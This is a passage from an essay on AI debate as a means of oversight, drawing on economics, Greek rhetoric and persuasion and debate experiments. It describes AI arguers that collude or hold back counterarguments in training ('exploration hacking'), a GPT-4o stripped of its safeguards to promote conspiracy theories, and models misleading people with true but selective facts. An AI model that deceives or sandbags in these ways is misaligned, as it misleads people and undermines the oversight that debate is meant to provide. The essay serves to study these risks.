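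I find this reply only half convincing, because people would have to trust the assistants instead of the judge. If the best available assistant is a copy of the arguer, people have no more reason to trust the copy than the original. They could give the copy a reason to find faults in the original, but that would make it an opposing arguer, and the first standard would become the second.

### Why an opponent doesn't need to be trusted

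Because only one side can win a debate, an opponent who finds a flaw in the first arguer's case wants to point it out for the same reason that a chess player wants to take an undefended queen. Equal skill makes it likely that the opponent will find any flaw that the first arguer knows about, and equal access means the first arguer can't safely misreport a document, because the opponent has it too. The opponent may also lie, but the first arguer is just as well placed to expose that. (Whether the judge can then tell who is lying is a separate problem.)

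The arguers must really compete, though. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, point out that if both arguers earn a reward when both answers look good, each can gain by keeping quiet about the other's mistakes. Buhl and colleagues worry about *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying a strategy during training so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a model might never use certain good counterarguments because it doesn't want people to know about them. They don't yet know how to rule this out, but they suggest, among other things, freezing one arguer and continuing to train the other against it. If the frozen arguer's rewards hardly fall, it probably wasn't holding back.

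### Rival advocates in economics

Since the 1980s, economists have studied the similar question of whether a decision-maker should listen to rival advocates or send out a neutral investigator.

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, considered advocates who can hide facts but not alter them, because the listener can verify whatever they disclose. A sophisticated listener may then need only one advocate, because silence is informative. If a landlord shows a shrewd tenant every room except the bathroom, the tenant can infer that something is probably wrong with it. To draw such inferences, the listener must know which facts matter and what the advocate wants. An unsophisticated listener learns only what somebody actually discloses. Competition between advocates doesn't generally solve this problem, but it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed.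 Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, summarise the condition as requiring that, whatever the facts are, some advocate wants them known. Hearing from the landlord's letting agent as well wouldn't help an unsophisticated tenant, because the agent also wants to avoid discussing the bathroom.

Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared an arbitrator who hears both parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties gives strictly better decisions, even when the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator who hears them can choose who bears the burden of proof. For example, if a builder has kept all the site records, the householder has none, and neither produces anything decisive, an arbitrator who puts the burden on the builder can treat the missing records as a sign that they were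 unfavourable. Shin (1996), in a working paper with the same title, traces the advantage to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in an interested party's information is worth more than the last, which isn't true of the investigator's. Part of the advantage may simply come from having more information. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that Shin's two advocates each receive an independent piece of information, while the investigator receives only one.

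Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole (1999) gave a different argument for advocates, based on pay. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain it in *Sequential Advocacy*. A decision-maker can choose project A, project B or the status quo, and hires people to look for evidence. Looking takes effort that the decision-maker can't observe, so pay can depend only on the decision. Suppose a single investigator has found evidence for A. If the investigator then finds evidence for B, the two cancel out and the decision is the status quo, just as if nobody had looked. Paying the investigator when A or B is chosen therefore discourages the second search, but paying when the status quo is chosen rewards not looking at all.

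Two advocates avoid this problem. Suppose each search costs £10 in effort and finds evidence half the time. The decision-maker promises each advocate £40 if their own project is chosen and nothing otherwise. An advocate who searches wins when they find evidence and the rival doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time, so the expected pay of £10 just covers the cost. Beniers and colleagues found that it is harder to get both advocates to search when evidence can arrive at different times. If A's advocate finds something early, B's advocate can at best restore the status quo, and will stop looking unless they are paid for that outcome too. Beniers and colleagues propose having one advocate search first and setting the other's pay after seeing the result.

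These results don't show that an opponent is better than a stronger judge. Shin's investigator is only as well informed as the parties, and Dewatripont and Tirole's might be able to find everything but has no reason to try. The results do suggest that rivalry can make up for a lack of neutrality, but it doesn't always do so. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, modelled both a court that compares each side's most favourable evidence and an idealised investigator who averages a sample of the evidence. They found that neither is always better.

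### What counts as equal access?

Competition can even reduce how much information comes out. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two firms each sell a drug that works well for any given patient with probability 0.2. Half the patients will buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half will buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each firm can either reveal how well its drug works for each patient or reveal nothing.

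| | Firm 2 reveals nothing | Firm 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 reveals nothing** | 25% each | Firm 1: 40%, Firm 2: 20% |
| **Firm 1 reveals** | Firm 1: 20%, Firm 2: 40% | 34% each |

The percentages are shares of all patients. Both firms would sell more if both revealed, but each does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If the firms colluded to maximise their joint sales, patients would learn everything.

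The result changes if each firm can also publish the facts about its rival's drug. Each then wants to expose the other, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by changing its policy alone. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a condition they call *Blackwell-connected*, which holds when each advocate, whatever the others disclose, can alone bring about any more informative outcome that all of them could have produced together. Competition then can't leave the listener with less information than collusion would, whatever the advocates want. Without the condition, there are always some advocates' preferences for which competition leaves the listener less informed.

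This is the most exact version of "equal access" I know of. It requires that the critic be able to examine the first arguer's evidence, not just have an equal amount of evidence about something else. Two firms with equally good laboratories don't meet it if each can test only its own drug. The theorem also assumes that disclosure is free, that everyone sees the results and that nobody can hide a useful fact among many useless ones. The last assumption often fails with human judges.

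Most of these models rule out lying. Vaccari's *Efficient communication in organizations* allows it but assumes that bigger lies take more resources, as when a manager diverts staff to fabricating figures. Consulting one biased adviser always leads to wasteful attempts at persuasion. Consulting several in private can work, but not if they agree on a story beforehand. Hearing advisers with opposed interests publicly, one after the other, is the only simple arrangement that gets the right decision, wastes nothing on lies and resists collusion. The first report determines how much the second adviser has to prove. The similarity to a debate is encouraging, but both advisers in the model already know which decision is better.

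### When feature debate finds the truth

Kovařík and Carey built a simple mathematical model in which the judge's patience is limited. In a *feature debate*, the world is an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a number f that depends on some of them. Both arguers know the whole list. They each give an answer, a₁ and a₂, and then take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. Lying doesn't pay because the judge can check a feature. The judge starts with accurate probabilities, updates them correctly and ends with an estimate f̂. The first arguer scores

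*|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,*

and the second scores the negative of that, so each wants the judge to finish near their own answer.

If f depends on at most N features, debate gives the right answer, because either arguer alone can reveal all the relevant features. With N + 1 relevant features, the error can reach 1, the maximum, and for some questions it averages ½. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

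A question can be unfair to one side. Suppose a machine is safe only if all 11 of its bolts are sound, and each arguer has ten turns. The honest arguer, who says the machine is safe, reveals ten sound bolts and runs out of turns, while the opponent reveals nothing about the bolts. If sound bolts are rare, the judge will still think the machine is almost certainly unsafe.

A debate can also be *unstable*. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of lamps are lit, and the judge knows that lit lamps are rare. Each time an arguer reveals a lit lamp, the judge assumes it is the last and confidently switches sides. This judge behaves like the councillor in the factory case but makes no mistake in reasoning.

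Finally, an arguer can use *distracting evidence*. The dishonest side reveals an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely fix, such as an inspector's name on a list of suspended inspectors. The honest side must then spend a turn showing that the suspension was lifted. Some problems take many turns to explain away, so a few of them can use up all the honest side's time. (Obfuscated arguments are worse still, because neither side can locate the flaw.)

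Swapping the speaking order gives a partial test for such failures. Suppose optimal arguers leave the judge's estimate at 0.3 in one order and 0.7 in the other. The true answer must be at least 0.2 away from one of these, so the worst-case error is at least half the gap. But a small gap doesn't prove that the debate worked. In the most extreme version of the bolts case, the judge's estimate ends at 0 in both orders although the truth is 1.

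Debate does much better when the pieces of evidence are independent, as the pros and cons of a used car roughly are. We can then write the judge's belief as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where 0 means even odds and each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Suppose the judge starts at 0, the points for the car are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the points against it are worth 2 and 1. With two turns each, both sides use their strongest points and the judge ends at 5 − 3 = 2, a probability of about 0.88. With all the evidence, the judge would end at 3, or about 0.95. The order of speaking makes no difference, and the error comes only from the unused evidence.

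The model can also give accurate answers when each feature has at most half the influence of the one before and arguers reveal features one binary digit at a time. After N rounds, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where L limits how much f can vary and ⌊√N⌋ is √N rounded down. For L = 1, 16 rounds guarantee an answer within 1/16 of the truth, even if infinitely many features are relevant.

The judge in this model is unsophisticated in Milgrom and Roberts's sense, because it ignores that the arguers choose what to reveal. A judge who asked why the opponent kept talking about paint might do better. Kovařík and Carey also leave out high-level claims such as "all the bolts are sound", which an opponent would have to challenge by naming a bad bolt. They think such claims are probably critical to making debate work, and a claim of this kind would help in the bolts case.

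### Four cases that separate the two standards

The table shows whether each critic could reverse the judge's verdict on a bad argument.

| Case | Stronger trusted judge | Opposing arguer with equal access | Which standard does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both critics can find and explain the flaw | Yes | Yes | Neither, but the opponent needs less trust |
| An expert senses the flaw but can't explain it | Yes, if the judge may defer | No | Stronger judge |
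| Only the first arguer holds the evidence | Not through expertise alone | Yes, if the evidence is shared and the judge can check it | Opposing arguer |
| Both opponents share the same error | Yes, if the stronger judge doesn't share it too | No | Stronger judge |

The stroke advertisement belongs in the first row because the patient can understand the critic's reply without trusting the critic. In such cases I would choose the equally informed opponent, since it's usually easier to check that two people have read the same report than that one of them is honest.

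For the second row, suppose a dealer has persuasive papers for a supposed Vermeer, and a museum curator feels at once that the painting is wrong but can't say why. A buyer who knows the curator's record may sensibly back out. A rival dealer might have just as good an eye, but rivals say a painting looks wrong whether it does or not, so the buyer learns nothing from the rival's objection. If the definition requires a reason the judge can follow, the curator can't produce a reversal either, and the dealer's argument doesn't count as misleading. That requirement seems too strict for fields where much expert knowledge is hard to put into words.

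In Irving and colleagues' example of evidence that only one side holds, one arguer flips a coin without revealing the result. If that arguer falsely reports heads, expertise in statistics does not help a critic object. But under the equal-access standard, a competent critic has also seen the coin, so the false report counts as misleading, provided that the critic can show the coin to the judge. Nobody can apply this test until someone uncovers the coin, and the same problem arises when a company withholds unfavourable trials. A judge with Christiano's universality would also know the result, but only because universality is defined to include everything the arguer knows.

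A shared error is the most worrying case for AI debate. Suppose two copies of a model have both learned the wrong melting point for an alloy from a faulty handbook. They debate whether an engine part is safe, but neither questions the melting point. Feature debate can't represent this failure, because its arguers know everything about the world. M might not help either if the human judges learned from the same handbook. Exposing the error takes a critic with a different source, such as an engineer who has melted the alloy. Copying a model is the easiest way to get two equally skilled arguers, but it also copies the model's mistakes, so debates between copies need at least occasional checks by someone who learned the subject elsewhere.

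## Can a skilled arguer turn people either way, whatever the truth?

Imagine a barrister who tosses a coin before each trial, prosecutes on heads, defends on tails, and always wins. The verdicts would tell us how the coin landed and nothing about the defendants. A critic with the same gift would ruin the critic-based definition. That critic could reverse the verdict on any argument at all, so every argument would count as misleading, including the sound ones. (An honest stronger judge wouldn't use the gift against an argument they believed, but an opposing arguer has to take the other side whatever the truth is.)

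Real critics can't always turn people either way, but how close they come matters. Suppose judges have heard 200 arguments, of which 100 led them to a true verdict and 100 to a false one. A critic answers all 200 and reverses 90 of the false verdicts and 30 of the true ones. Of the 120 reversals, 90 are corrections, so a reversal is fairly good evidence that the original argument was bad. A more gifted critic reverses 99 false verdicts and 95 true ones. This critic corrects more false verdicts, but only 99 of the 194 reversals, about 51%, are corrections, so a reversal is almost no evidence that the original argument was bad.

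In general, if a critic can reverse a share b of the bad arguments and a share g of the good ones,

*odds that an argument was bad, after a reversal = odds before × b/g.*

Researchers can measure b and g only on questions with known answers. The most useful experiments here therefore use quiz questions and conspiracy theories rather than the political and medical choices that made the definition attractive.

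### The Greek quarrel over rhetoric

Greeks were already arguing about this in the fifth century BC. Protagoras, who travelled from city to city teaching for a fee, openly set out to make the weaker argument the stronger, and wrote a work called *Counter-Arguments*. He may have influenced *Dissoi Logoi* ("double arguments"), an anonymous treatise that most scholars date to around 400 BC. Its first chapter gives arguments on both sides of whether good and bad are the same thing. One side is that they are the same, because one thing can be good for some people and bad for others. The chapter ends with the opposite view, that they are different, because otherwise being ill would be good for the sick as well as bad for them.

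In Plato's *Gorgias*, the famous rhetoric teacher Gorgias tells Socrates that he has often gone with his brother or other doctors to see patients who refused medicine or surgery, and has persuaded them after the doctor failed. He also claims that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get it, because an orator can out-talk any expert "before a multitude". The same skill that persuades patients to accept treatment could therefore persuade a city to appoint a physician who knows no medicine. Gorgias thinks teachers of rhetoric are no more to blame for such misuse than a boxing teacher whose pupil hits his father.

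The best-known performance came in 155 BC. According to *The Embassy of 155 B.C.*, Athens had sent three philosophers to Rome to negotiate over its intervention in the city of Oropos. One of them was Carneades, a member of the school Plato founded. More than four centuries later, Lactantius wrote in *Of Folly, Wisdom, Piety, Equity, and Justice* that Carneades spoke at length in praise of justice before an audience that included Cato, then refuted his own case the next day.

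Cicero's *On the Republic* preserves parts of the attack, which a character called Philus reluctantly repeats. Philus argues that if justice were natural, it would be the same for everyone, as heat and cold are. But the Cretans think piracy honourable, and the Romans forbid the peoples beyond the Alps to plant vines and olives, so that their own will be worth more. Another character, Laelius, answers that a single true law holds at Rome and at Athens, now and always.

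Nobody seems to have recorded what the Roman audience believed on either evening. Carneades could evidently compose two strong speeches, but we don't know that he changed anyone's mind. Cicero swapped the order, putting the attack on justice first and the defence last. A listener who tends to side with the last speaker would have doubted justice after Carneades' performance but believed in it after Cicero's version.

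The main reply to Protagoras is in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*. Aristotle agreed that students should learn to argue both sides, so that they could see the facts clearly and refute anyone who argued unfairly. But he held that things that are true and better are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". When judges decided wrongly, he blamed the speakers on the right side for arguing poorly. Lactantius similarly thought that Carneades won so easily because the philosophers defending justice didn't know what it was.

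Aristotle allowed for exceptions. He thought that some audiences can't follow instruction, even from a speaker with exact knowledge, and that judges deciding other people's affairs tend to surrender to the litigants instead of judging between them. He also compared stirring up a judge's anger or pity to warping a carpenter's rule before using it.

Gorgias and Aristotle could both be right, because they make different comparisons. Gorgias pits a trained speaker against a doctor with no training in speaking, while Aristotle compares true and false cases argued by equally able people. The critic-based definition, at least in the version with an opposing arguer, needs only Aristotle's claim, which amounts to saying that b is larger than g when skill is equal. Irving and colleagues' hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie is similar. Aristotle offered no measurements, but researchers can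 now get some by having the same persuader argue both the true case and the false one.

### One AI model, two sets of instructions

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, did this with 2,724 Americans in three experiments. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75. Each remaining participant then exchanged up to ten messages with GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory.

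The first experiment, with 1,092 people, used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to remove its safeguards. The instructions allowed it to lie and invent evidence. Average belief rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it, a difference in size that could be due to chance. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99.

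The second experiment, with 814 people, used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's safeguards in place. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.9 when the model argued against it. The safeguards did almost nothing, since the model promoted conspiracy theories just as readily when told to.

Participants started near the middle of the scale, so the researchers' random choice decided which side of 50 the average participant ended up on. This is very close to the example of the coin-tossing barrister. Participants also rated the arguments for the theories higher than those against them (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84), and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments in favor.

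Truth may still have made a difference, though. Costello and colleagues chose undecided people, who are presumably the easiest to sway either way. They also acknowledge that conspiracy theories are an imperfect stand-in for falsehoods, because some conspiracies are real. And belief moved differently in the two directions, which the averages don't show. Arguing against a theory shifted 16% of people by 40 points or more, while arguing for one shifted only 8% that far. Small shifts were more common when the model argued for a theory. The model seems to have persuaded many people that a theory might have something to it, and a smaller number to give one up almost completely. The researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, so it needs a new test.

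In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. Arguing against a theory lowered belief by 11.2 points, about as much as before, but arguing for one now raised belief by only 4.8 points.

Part of that drop came from refusals. In about 15% of the conversations where the model was told to promote the theory, it didn't really try, and belief fell by 14.4 points. The researchers read a sample of these conversations and found that the model often drifted into arguing against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts. But even when the model did try, its effect was 67% smaller than in the second experiment.

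This is good evidence for a restricted form of Aristotle's claim, that the true side is easier to argue if the speaker sticks to the truth. But the critic-based definition can't rely on that restriction, because a dishonest arguer will ignore it.

The rule also didn't completely stop the model from misleading people. Costello and colleagues suspect *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression, as the advertisement about halving the risk of stroke did. The model could pick out suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them. It seems to have done this often even when it was free to lie. An automated fact-checker scored every claim in the conversations. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.4 points even in the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory.

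### How close does the correction come to testing the definition?

The researchers couldn't ethically leave people believing things that an AI model had talked them into, so everyone who had heard the case *for* a theory then talked with another copy of the model. This copy had the full transcript of the first conversation and the first copy's instructions, and its job was to rebut each false claim specifically. Participants then rated the theory a third time.

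In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points from its level after the misleading conversation and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. (The separate estimates don't add up exactly.) In the second, it fell by 14.6 points and ended 3.2 points below where it had started.

This is nearly the procedure in the definition. If a is the first conversation and c is the correction, the second rating is J(a) and the third is J(a, c). Unlike in Carling and colleagues' statin trial, the same person judges the same question before and after hearing a critic.

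The main limitation is that every participant received a warning as well as the critic's rebuttal, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Before the second conversation, participants read that the AI may have given them false or misleading information, and they had to answer questions to confirm that they understood this. Some may have lowered their ratings because of the warning, and might have done so even if the critic had said nothing useful. An experiment could test this by giving some people only the warning, some only the rebuttal, and others both.

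In the terms used earlier, the critic was a stronger trusted judge rather than an opposing arguer, because the researchers had vouched for it and it could read its opponent's private instructions. The first model had no chance to answer, so the result is evidence about simple reversal and doesn't show whether the change was stable. The result is also an average on a 100-point scale, which doesn't show how many individuals crossed from one side of 50 to the other.

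A more basic gap is that nobody tested the reverse correction, in which people who had heard the case *against* a theory would then meet a second model arguing *for* it. Without that comparison, we have a rough estimate of b, the critic's power against bad arguments, but none of g, its power against good ones. If a dishonest critic could have undone the sound conversations just as thoroughly, we could infer very little from the 17.7-point fall about which conversations were misleading.

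People who heard only the case against a theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level of belief, while people who heard the case for it and then the correction ended only 5.8 points below. This gap is slightly worrying because some of the first argument's influence may have outlasted its rebuttal, as one would expect from laboratory work on retracted claims, but the conversations differed in too many ways to be sure.

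### A quiz with right answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used questions that have a correct answer, so its results bear on both b and g. The main experiment had 1,242 participants, of whom 888 took a quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. The quiz had ten questions with two options each, drawn from trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some people took it alone, and the rest chatted during each question with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI model from Anthropic. For each question, persuaders were randomly assigned to push either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for being right, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were pushing. Quiz takers didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, only that the advice "may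 or may not be helpful".

| Who advised the quiz taker | Correct answers when the adviser pushed the right answer | Correct answers when the adviser pushed the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, whether arguing for the right answer or the wrong one. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 raised participants' accuracy by 8.3 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 17.5 points when it argued for the wrong one.

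Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong answers and raised it by 12.2 points when it argued for right ones, but it had more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. People working alone got 29.8% of answers wrong, so Claude in effect corrected 12.2 out of a possible 29.8 points, or 41%, and spoiled 15.1 out of a possible 70.2, or about 22%. If we treat these percentages as rough stand-ins for b and g, their ratio is about 1.9, so truth gave the persuader an advantage.

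Before any persuasion, the odds that an answer was wrong were 29.8 to 70.2, or about 0.42. The formula for the odds multiplies this by 1.9, which gives 0.81, or a probability of about 45% that the original answer was wrong. So if we knew only that Claude had changed somebody's answer, it would be slightly more likely that Claude had talked them out of the truth than into it. The same calculation for the human persuaders gives almost exactly even odds. When judges are mostly right to begin with, a reversal may not be informative even if truth has a real advantage.

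These figures are approximate because they come from comparing groups of people, not the same person before and after, and from assuming that nobody moved away from the persuader's position. The people who were wrong may also have been less sure of their answers and so easier to move. And the quiz takers started from their own hunches, whereas the definition starts from an argument that people have already heard.

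The quiz takers became harder to fool. Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points at the first question and shrank by about 1 point with each question after that, almost entirely because of questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had caught Claude, meaning they stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while it argued for the wrong one, they went along with it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Catching a human persuader in the same way made no detectable difference. So people can learn to discount an unreliable speaker, but only if they already know some of the answers, and judges don't know them in the cases the definition was designed for.

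### Does persuasion come from saying more?

Politics is a harder test because there is usually no agreed answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults each talk to one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them of a particular position. The 707 issues were politically balanced, so the models argued for both left-wing and right-wing positions. The researchers could not mark the resulting opinions right or wrong, but they could check the models' individual claims. They used AI to check 466,769 claims and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

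Of the eight strategies tested, which included storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values, supplying facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Adapting the message to the individual listener helped by less than half a point on average.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to supply information, its checkable claims per conversation rose from fewer than 10 to more than 25, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

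The evidence suggests that lies don't persuade better than truths. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false claims weren't more persuasive either. The false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

By contrast, Costello and colleagues' model lost most of its power to promote conspiracy theories once it had to be truthful. A likely explanation is that a truthful persuader can find plenty to say for or against almost any serious policy on housing or taxes, but far less to support a faked moon landing. If so, the natural advantage Aristotle saw in truth will be largest where one side is plainly false and smallest in the balanced disputes where people most need a test for misleading arguments.

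*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how much more persuasive AI is than the best human persuaders. The experiments involved 6,923 listeners and 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional charity canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the ten policy positions, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

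| Persuader | Change in opinion, compared with a chat about something neutral |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models | about 13.9 points |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. Among listeners who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans. Even a very able persuader therefore failed to win over about half of the opponents.

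In the last experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, but they increased the average donation by only 6.6p compared with a neutral chat, while the AI increased it by 21.3p.

The AI's advantage again seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed an AI down and limited it to messages of human length, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

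A world champion debater with the same documents is still not an equal opponent for an AI that makes about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. Even the coached debaters averaged fewer than five. A fair test would have to either limit the AI or give the human critic an AI too. Listeners need someone to point out errors, because they were poor at noticing them alone. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied.

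Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted the listeners again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Even a stable reversal could fade in this way. The study also doesn't show whether the same persuaders could have turned the same people the other way, because the persuaders argued for positions that the debaters had picked as the easiest to defend.

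In all these experiments, nobody was there to answer the persuader. A skilled arguer in that position can clearly move people towards truth or away from it, and AI models now do both better than most humans can. The coin-tossing barrister, however, was winning trials against another barrister. An opponent who could point out the missing context in a true but misleading statement, or ask for the source of an invented one, might weaken the false side more than the true side. Or the two arguers might cancel each other out and leave the judge's view unchanged. We can't learn which will happen by measuring how well each side does alone.

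## Do people judge better when an opponent can answer?

Researchers test whether an opponent helps people judge by choosing questions with known answers, hiding the answers from the judges, and having one arguer defend the right answer while another defends a wrong one. The opponent has helped if judges are right more often after hearing both arguers than after hearing one or neither.

The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which one arguer advises the judge and no opponent replies. Researchers normally make the consultant argue for the wrong answer in half the cases, so a judge who always believes the consultant is right 50% of the time.

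In most debate experiments, the judge gives an opinion before anyone has spoken and another after both sides have finished, but none in between, so the experiments don't follow the critic-based definition step by step. To estimate what the critic added, we have to compare judges who heard a debate with judges who heard only a consultant.

### From digits to hidden stories

Irving and colleagues ran the earliest test, a digit game with a program as the judge. The program named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels. When a truthful arguer and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the truthful arguer won on 88.9% of the images.

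That result depended on making the liar name a false digit at the start. Without this rule, the truthful arguer won only 74.4% of the time. If the digit is a 4 and the liar has already said it's a 9, the liar must keep finding pixels that fit a 9 better than a 4. An uncommitted liar can wait to see which pixels the truthful arguer reveals, then steer the judge towards whichever of the nine wrong digits looks most likely.

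Even with the rule, some lies worked, mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The arguers could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. To rebut the claim that a 5 was an 8, the truthful arguer needed to point to the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke, and the game didn't allow that.

Early experiments had less success helping human judges. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on difficult reading-comprehension questions, and neither helped people answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes these early debates as often no better than simple baselines.

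Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found a clear gain from debate when they hid the text from the judge. The arguers, mostly students from a university debating team, had read a science-fiction story. The judge had not, and relied on their arguments and on short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which a single arguer faced no opponent. The debates were also about a third shorter.

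The researchers also looked at why judges went wrong. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts after debates, the truthful arguer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so nobody could answer the judge's latest reasoning.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the hidden stories but used AI models to argue. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, while people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

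They also varied how persuasive the arguers were, for example by having a model write several versions of an argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive consultants made the judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. When both debaters became more skilful, the truthful one gained more. This is encouraging for a definition that relies on equally matched arguers. However, marked quotations helped the truthful side by giving judges evidence that no liar could fake, and many real disputes lack such evidence.

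Because the text is hidden from the judge, debate might help only by getting the relevant passage to the judge. Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a wide range of tasks in 2024. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People seldom have an opinion about a story they haven't read, but they disagree strongly about COVID-19, the subject Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. From 650 candidates, they recruited 68 judges, half of whom accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of it. The judges assessed specific claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Holding mainstream opinions isn't enough to judge such claims correctly. For example, someone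 who firmly believes in masks may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks filter the air less well than surgical ones.

The arguers were copies of GPT-4o that could cite reference sources, and judges could question them over three rounds. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in 448 debates but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in 448 consultancies.

Consultancy, in which nobody answered the consultant, lowered the accuracy of judges with mainstream views from 63.4% to 55.9%, while debate raised it from 64.2% to 71.1%. When a consultant argued against a correct answer that a judge had given, mainstream judges kept their answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptical judges. Sceptical judges improved under both arrangements, and the difference between the arrangements could be due to chance.

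Rahman and colleagues also report results separately for consultants who argued for the right answer and those who argued for the wrong one, so we can estimate how adding an opponent changes judges' accuracy in each situation. Judges who heard only the case for the wrong answer were right about 37% of the time, and those who heard only the case for the right answer were right about 84% of the time. Judges who heard both were right 70% of the time.

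Adding an honest opponent to a misleading argument cut wrong verdicts from 63% to 30%, correcting about 52% of them. Adding a dishonest opponent to a sound argument cut right verdicts from 84% to 70%, reversing about 16% of them. The 52% and 16% are estimates of b and g, the shares of bad and good arguments that a critic can reverse, and their ratio is about 3.2. If an argument was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, a reversal makes it about 76% likely to be bad. A similar calculation for Claude's one-sided quiz conversations gave a ratio of only 1.9. The new estimate is rough for the same reasons as the earlier one, but it is much closer to what the definition needs.

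### Does debate correct people or protect them?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro and colleagues used subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and the 3D printing of human organs. They wrote a true and a false statement on each of 100 subtopics. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one is that the government paid for research into such flights and then decided they weren't viable. The researchers didn't have domain experts check the statements.

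Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges started with the right general belief (for example, that supersonic aircraft exist) and about half with the wrong one. The researchers analysed judgments from 507 people across all the human experiments.

In the main debate group of 92 people, accuracy on the specific statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group of 80, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. However, consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than after debate.

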